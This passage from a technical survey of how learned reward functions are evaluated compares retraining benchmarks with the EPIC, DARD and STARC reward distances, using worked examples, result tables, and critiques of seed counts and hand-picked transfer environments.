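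Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, found a milder case in a game where an agent has to reach goals while avoiding moving balls. New PPO policies trained on the true reward, the usual oracle, averaged 9.61. Policies trained on a reward learned from preferences averaged 10.8, and those trained on the true reward with shaping, which leaves the best policy unchanged, averaged 12.0. The standard errors over five seeds were at most 0.41, so chance is unlikely to explain the differences. An oracle trained on a sparse true reward can therefore score well below what is achievable.

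Wulfe and colleagues generated 128 random rewards for a simulated arm. Some were close to the true reward but trained poor policies, because they gave little reward except for reaching the goal. The researchers had found in earlier experiments that such policies eventually succeed if training continues.

A low score calls for the checks already described for frozen rewards that fail, such as comparing the expert's and the new policy's returns under the learned reward or continuing training from the expert's policy, but a high score needs different checks.

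| Extra run | Result if the reward is wrong or empty | Result if the reward is sound |
|---|---|---|
| Train on a constant reward with the same ending rule | The constant scores about as well | The constant scores much worse |
| Retrain with episodes of fixed length | The score collapses | The score holds |
| Retrain where a suspected shortcut and the goal lead to different places | The agent follows the shortcut | The agent reaches the goal |

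None of these runs is conclusive alone. For instance, a sound reward can fail the second check if exploration was manageable only because of the ending rule. Training an oracle with and without that rule would show whether this is the case.

### Measuring the distance between rewards

Gleave and colleagues proposed to leave out the new policy and compare the learned reward with the true one directly. Their measure, EPIC, has to ignore differences that leave the best policy unchanged. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) still treats this as a crucial property of any direct comparison. EPIC first removes shaping by replacing each reward with

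C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

where the capital letters S, A and S′ are states and actions drawn independently at random. Take two equally likely states with potentials of 0 and 10, γ = 0.9, and a reward that consists only of shaping. The step from the first state to the second pays 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9. The three terms in the average are −4.95, −4.5 and +0.45, which bring the total to 0.

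EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two corrected rewards over a sample of transitions and converts it into the distance √((1 − ρ)/2). The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposite ones.

EPIC compares rewards on randomly drawn transitions, including some that the source dynamics forbid but other dynamics might allow, so it can detect differences that retraining in one environment misses. In a 3 × 3 grid with a cliff, Gleave and colleagues compared two rewards that have the same best policy when every move succeeds but different best policies when the agent can slip. A retraining test without slipping could miss this difference, but the EPIC distance between the two rewards is 0.27.

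Gleave and colleagues also prove that a small distance limits the true return an agent can lose by optimising the learned reward. The loss is at most

16K‖R‖D / (1 − γ),

where D is the distance, ‖R‖ is the size of the true reward, and K is at least 1 and grows if the sample neglects transitions that the best policies make. This is a loose limit. If the true reward is always +1 or −1, then ‖R‖ is 1 and no policy can lose more than 2/(1 − γ), so the formula says nothing once D exceeds 1/8.

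The main experiment used the point maze with the moved wall. The researchers measured each learned reward's distance from the true one on three samples of transitions from the source maze, then trained new policies in both mazes with nine seeds. "Regression" is a network fitted directly to the true reward's values.

| Reward | Distance, random actions | Distance, expert | Distance, mixture | Return, source maze | Return, moved wall |
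|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| AIRL, state-only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, state-action | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| "Mirage" | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

Among the four learned rewards, those with a small EPIC distance from the true reward also had good returns, even after the wall had moved. Both AIRL rewards were far from the true one, so AIRL probably failed in the source maze because of the rewards and not just the new training runs. This isn't proof, because EPIC can assign a large distance to a reward that does no harm in a particular environment.

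In the last row, distance and retraining clearly disagree. Gleave and colleagues built Mirage to defeat their own distance measure. It equals the true reward except near one spot on the wrong side of the wall, where it gives more reward than the goal does. Random actions rarely reached that spot and the expert almost never did, so on those samples Mirage measured as closer to the true reward than any learned reward. Retraining exposed the fault because training pushes a policy toward high reward, and measuring distance on the mixed sample exposed it too.

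Retraining performance and distance from the true reward also rank the good rewards slightly differently. With the wall moved, the reward learned from preferences trained better policies than the regression reward, although it was further from the true reward.

Wulfe and colleagues object that EPIC compares rewards on impossible transitions. A network not trained on transitions like a household robot teleporting across a room will give them arbitrary values, which add error to the distance. Their measure, DARD, keeps most of EPIC's formula but draws the next states from a model of the dynamics. On a simulated arm, new policies returned 82.3 when trained with a regression reward and 32.8 when trained with a reward learned from preferences. On data from random actions, EPIC wrongly placed the preference reward closer to the true reward, at a distance of 0.165, than the regression reward, at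 0.182. DARD ordered them correctly, with 0.064 for the preference reward and 0.050 for the regression reward, but this small gap doesn't show how much worse the policy trained on the preference reward would be.

DARD loses some of EPIC's usefulness for transfer because it assumes that the dynamics will stay much the same. An experimenter could use a model of the target environment instead, but the distance, like a retraining score, would then apply only to that target. DARD also does poorly in the point maze, where it gave a regression reward a distance of 0.195 on random actions, against EPIC's 0.015. Neighbouring positions in the maze have almost equal rewards, so DARD mostly compares noise. When Wulfe and colleagues made each time step five times longer, DARD's distance fell to 0.016.

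*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) introduced a family of distances that give both upper and lower bounds on worst-case loss. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) explains that without a lower bound, a reward that causes little loss can still be far from the true one. Over 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random problems, the correlation with lost return was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for a STARC distance. On a simulated arm, however, the estimated STARC distance between the true reward and a shaped copy was 0.90, when the correct value is 0. The estimated distance to the exact opposite of the true reward was 1.71. The estimates still ranked the rewards correctly, but their size would mislead anyone judging whether a single reward was good enough.

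### What the benchmarks have in common

All these distances and the usual retraining score depend on knowing the true reward. Michaud and colleagues point out that people turn to reward learning precisely when nobody can write that reward down. Defenders of the benchmarks can reply that scoring requires a known true reward. That is a better defense of some features the benchmarks share than of others.

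Most of the experts were policies trained by reinforcement learning on the true reward. They behave much as IRL algorithms assume, so success with them is weak evidence that a method would learn a transferable reward from people. Kostrikov and colleagues used demonstrations that people gave in virtual reality, which they describe as noisy and possibly suboptimal, but they tested imitation, not retraining. There is a good reason to use trained policies as experts, because when the demonstrator's goal is unknown, a low score could mean that the reward is wrong or that the demonstrator wanted something else.

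As a compromise, Gleave and colleagues suggest that benchmark designers build a stand-in for the true reward from a large set of human data. EPIC distances obey the triangle inequality, so if the stand-in is within 0.05 of the true reward and a learned reward is within 0.10 of the stand-in, the learned reward is within 0.15 of the true reward. However, it is difficult to establish how close the stand-in is to the true reward.

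In the walking tasks, the true reward is close to forward speed, with smaller terms for effort and sometimes for staying upright. A reward network can get most of this right with a positive weight on one input, so success on these tasks is weak evidence that a method could recover a goal with several parts. The defenders' reply works better for failures, since a method that can't learn "go forwards" is unlikely to learn anything harder. But tasks with a known reward don't have to be this simple. Freire and colleagues' tasks also have known rewards, and each isolates one difficulty. In one, the learner must find two useful inputs among 20 of pure noise. In another, it starts in a branch of a decision tree that the expert never enters, so the demonstrations don't show which way to go.

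Many of the studies used three to five seeds, which weakens claims about reliability and about close rankings. If a method succeeds in three out of three independent runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as 63%, at 95% confidence. After five straight successes the limit is 45%, and after 15 it is 18%. Large gaps, such as the 172 points between AIRL's two versions on the disabled ant, are still convincing with so few seeds. Having a known ground truth doesn't justify small samples, because a program can then do the scoring and each extra seed takes only computing time.

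Many transfer results also come from one or two target environments that the researchers picked by hand. They are evidence that a reward still works after a particular wall is moved or a particular pair of legs is disabled, but not that it is robust to new dynamics in general. Picking by hand does let researchers choose a change that makes the old policy fail. When Kleine Buening and colleagues varied the bodies of two robots more broadly, the old policies often kept working, which made for a weak test of the reward. But a hand-picked target can also be a weak test. For example, any reward that rises towards the goal may still work after the wall is moved.

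When the true reward is known, researchers can test a learned reward in any number of simulated target environments, including ones designed to make a suspected shortcut fail. Villin and colleagues scored their rewards under 1,000 unseen dynamics, though only in problems with 20 states.
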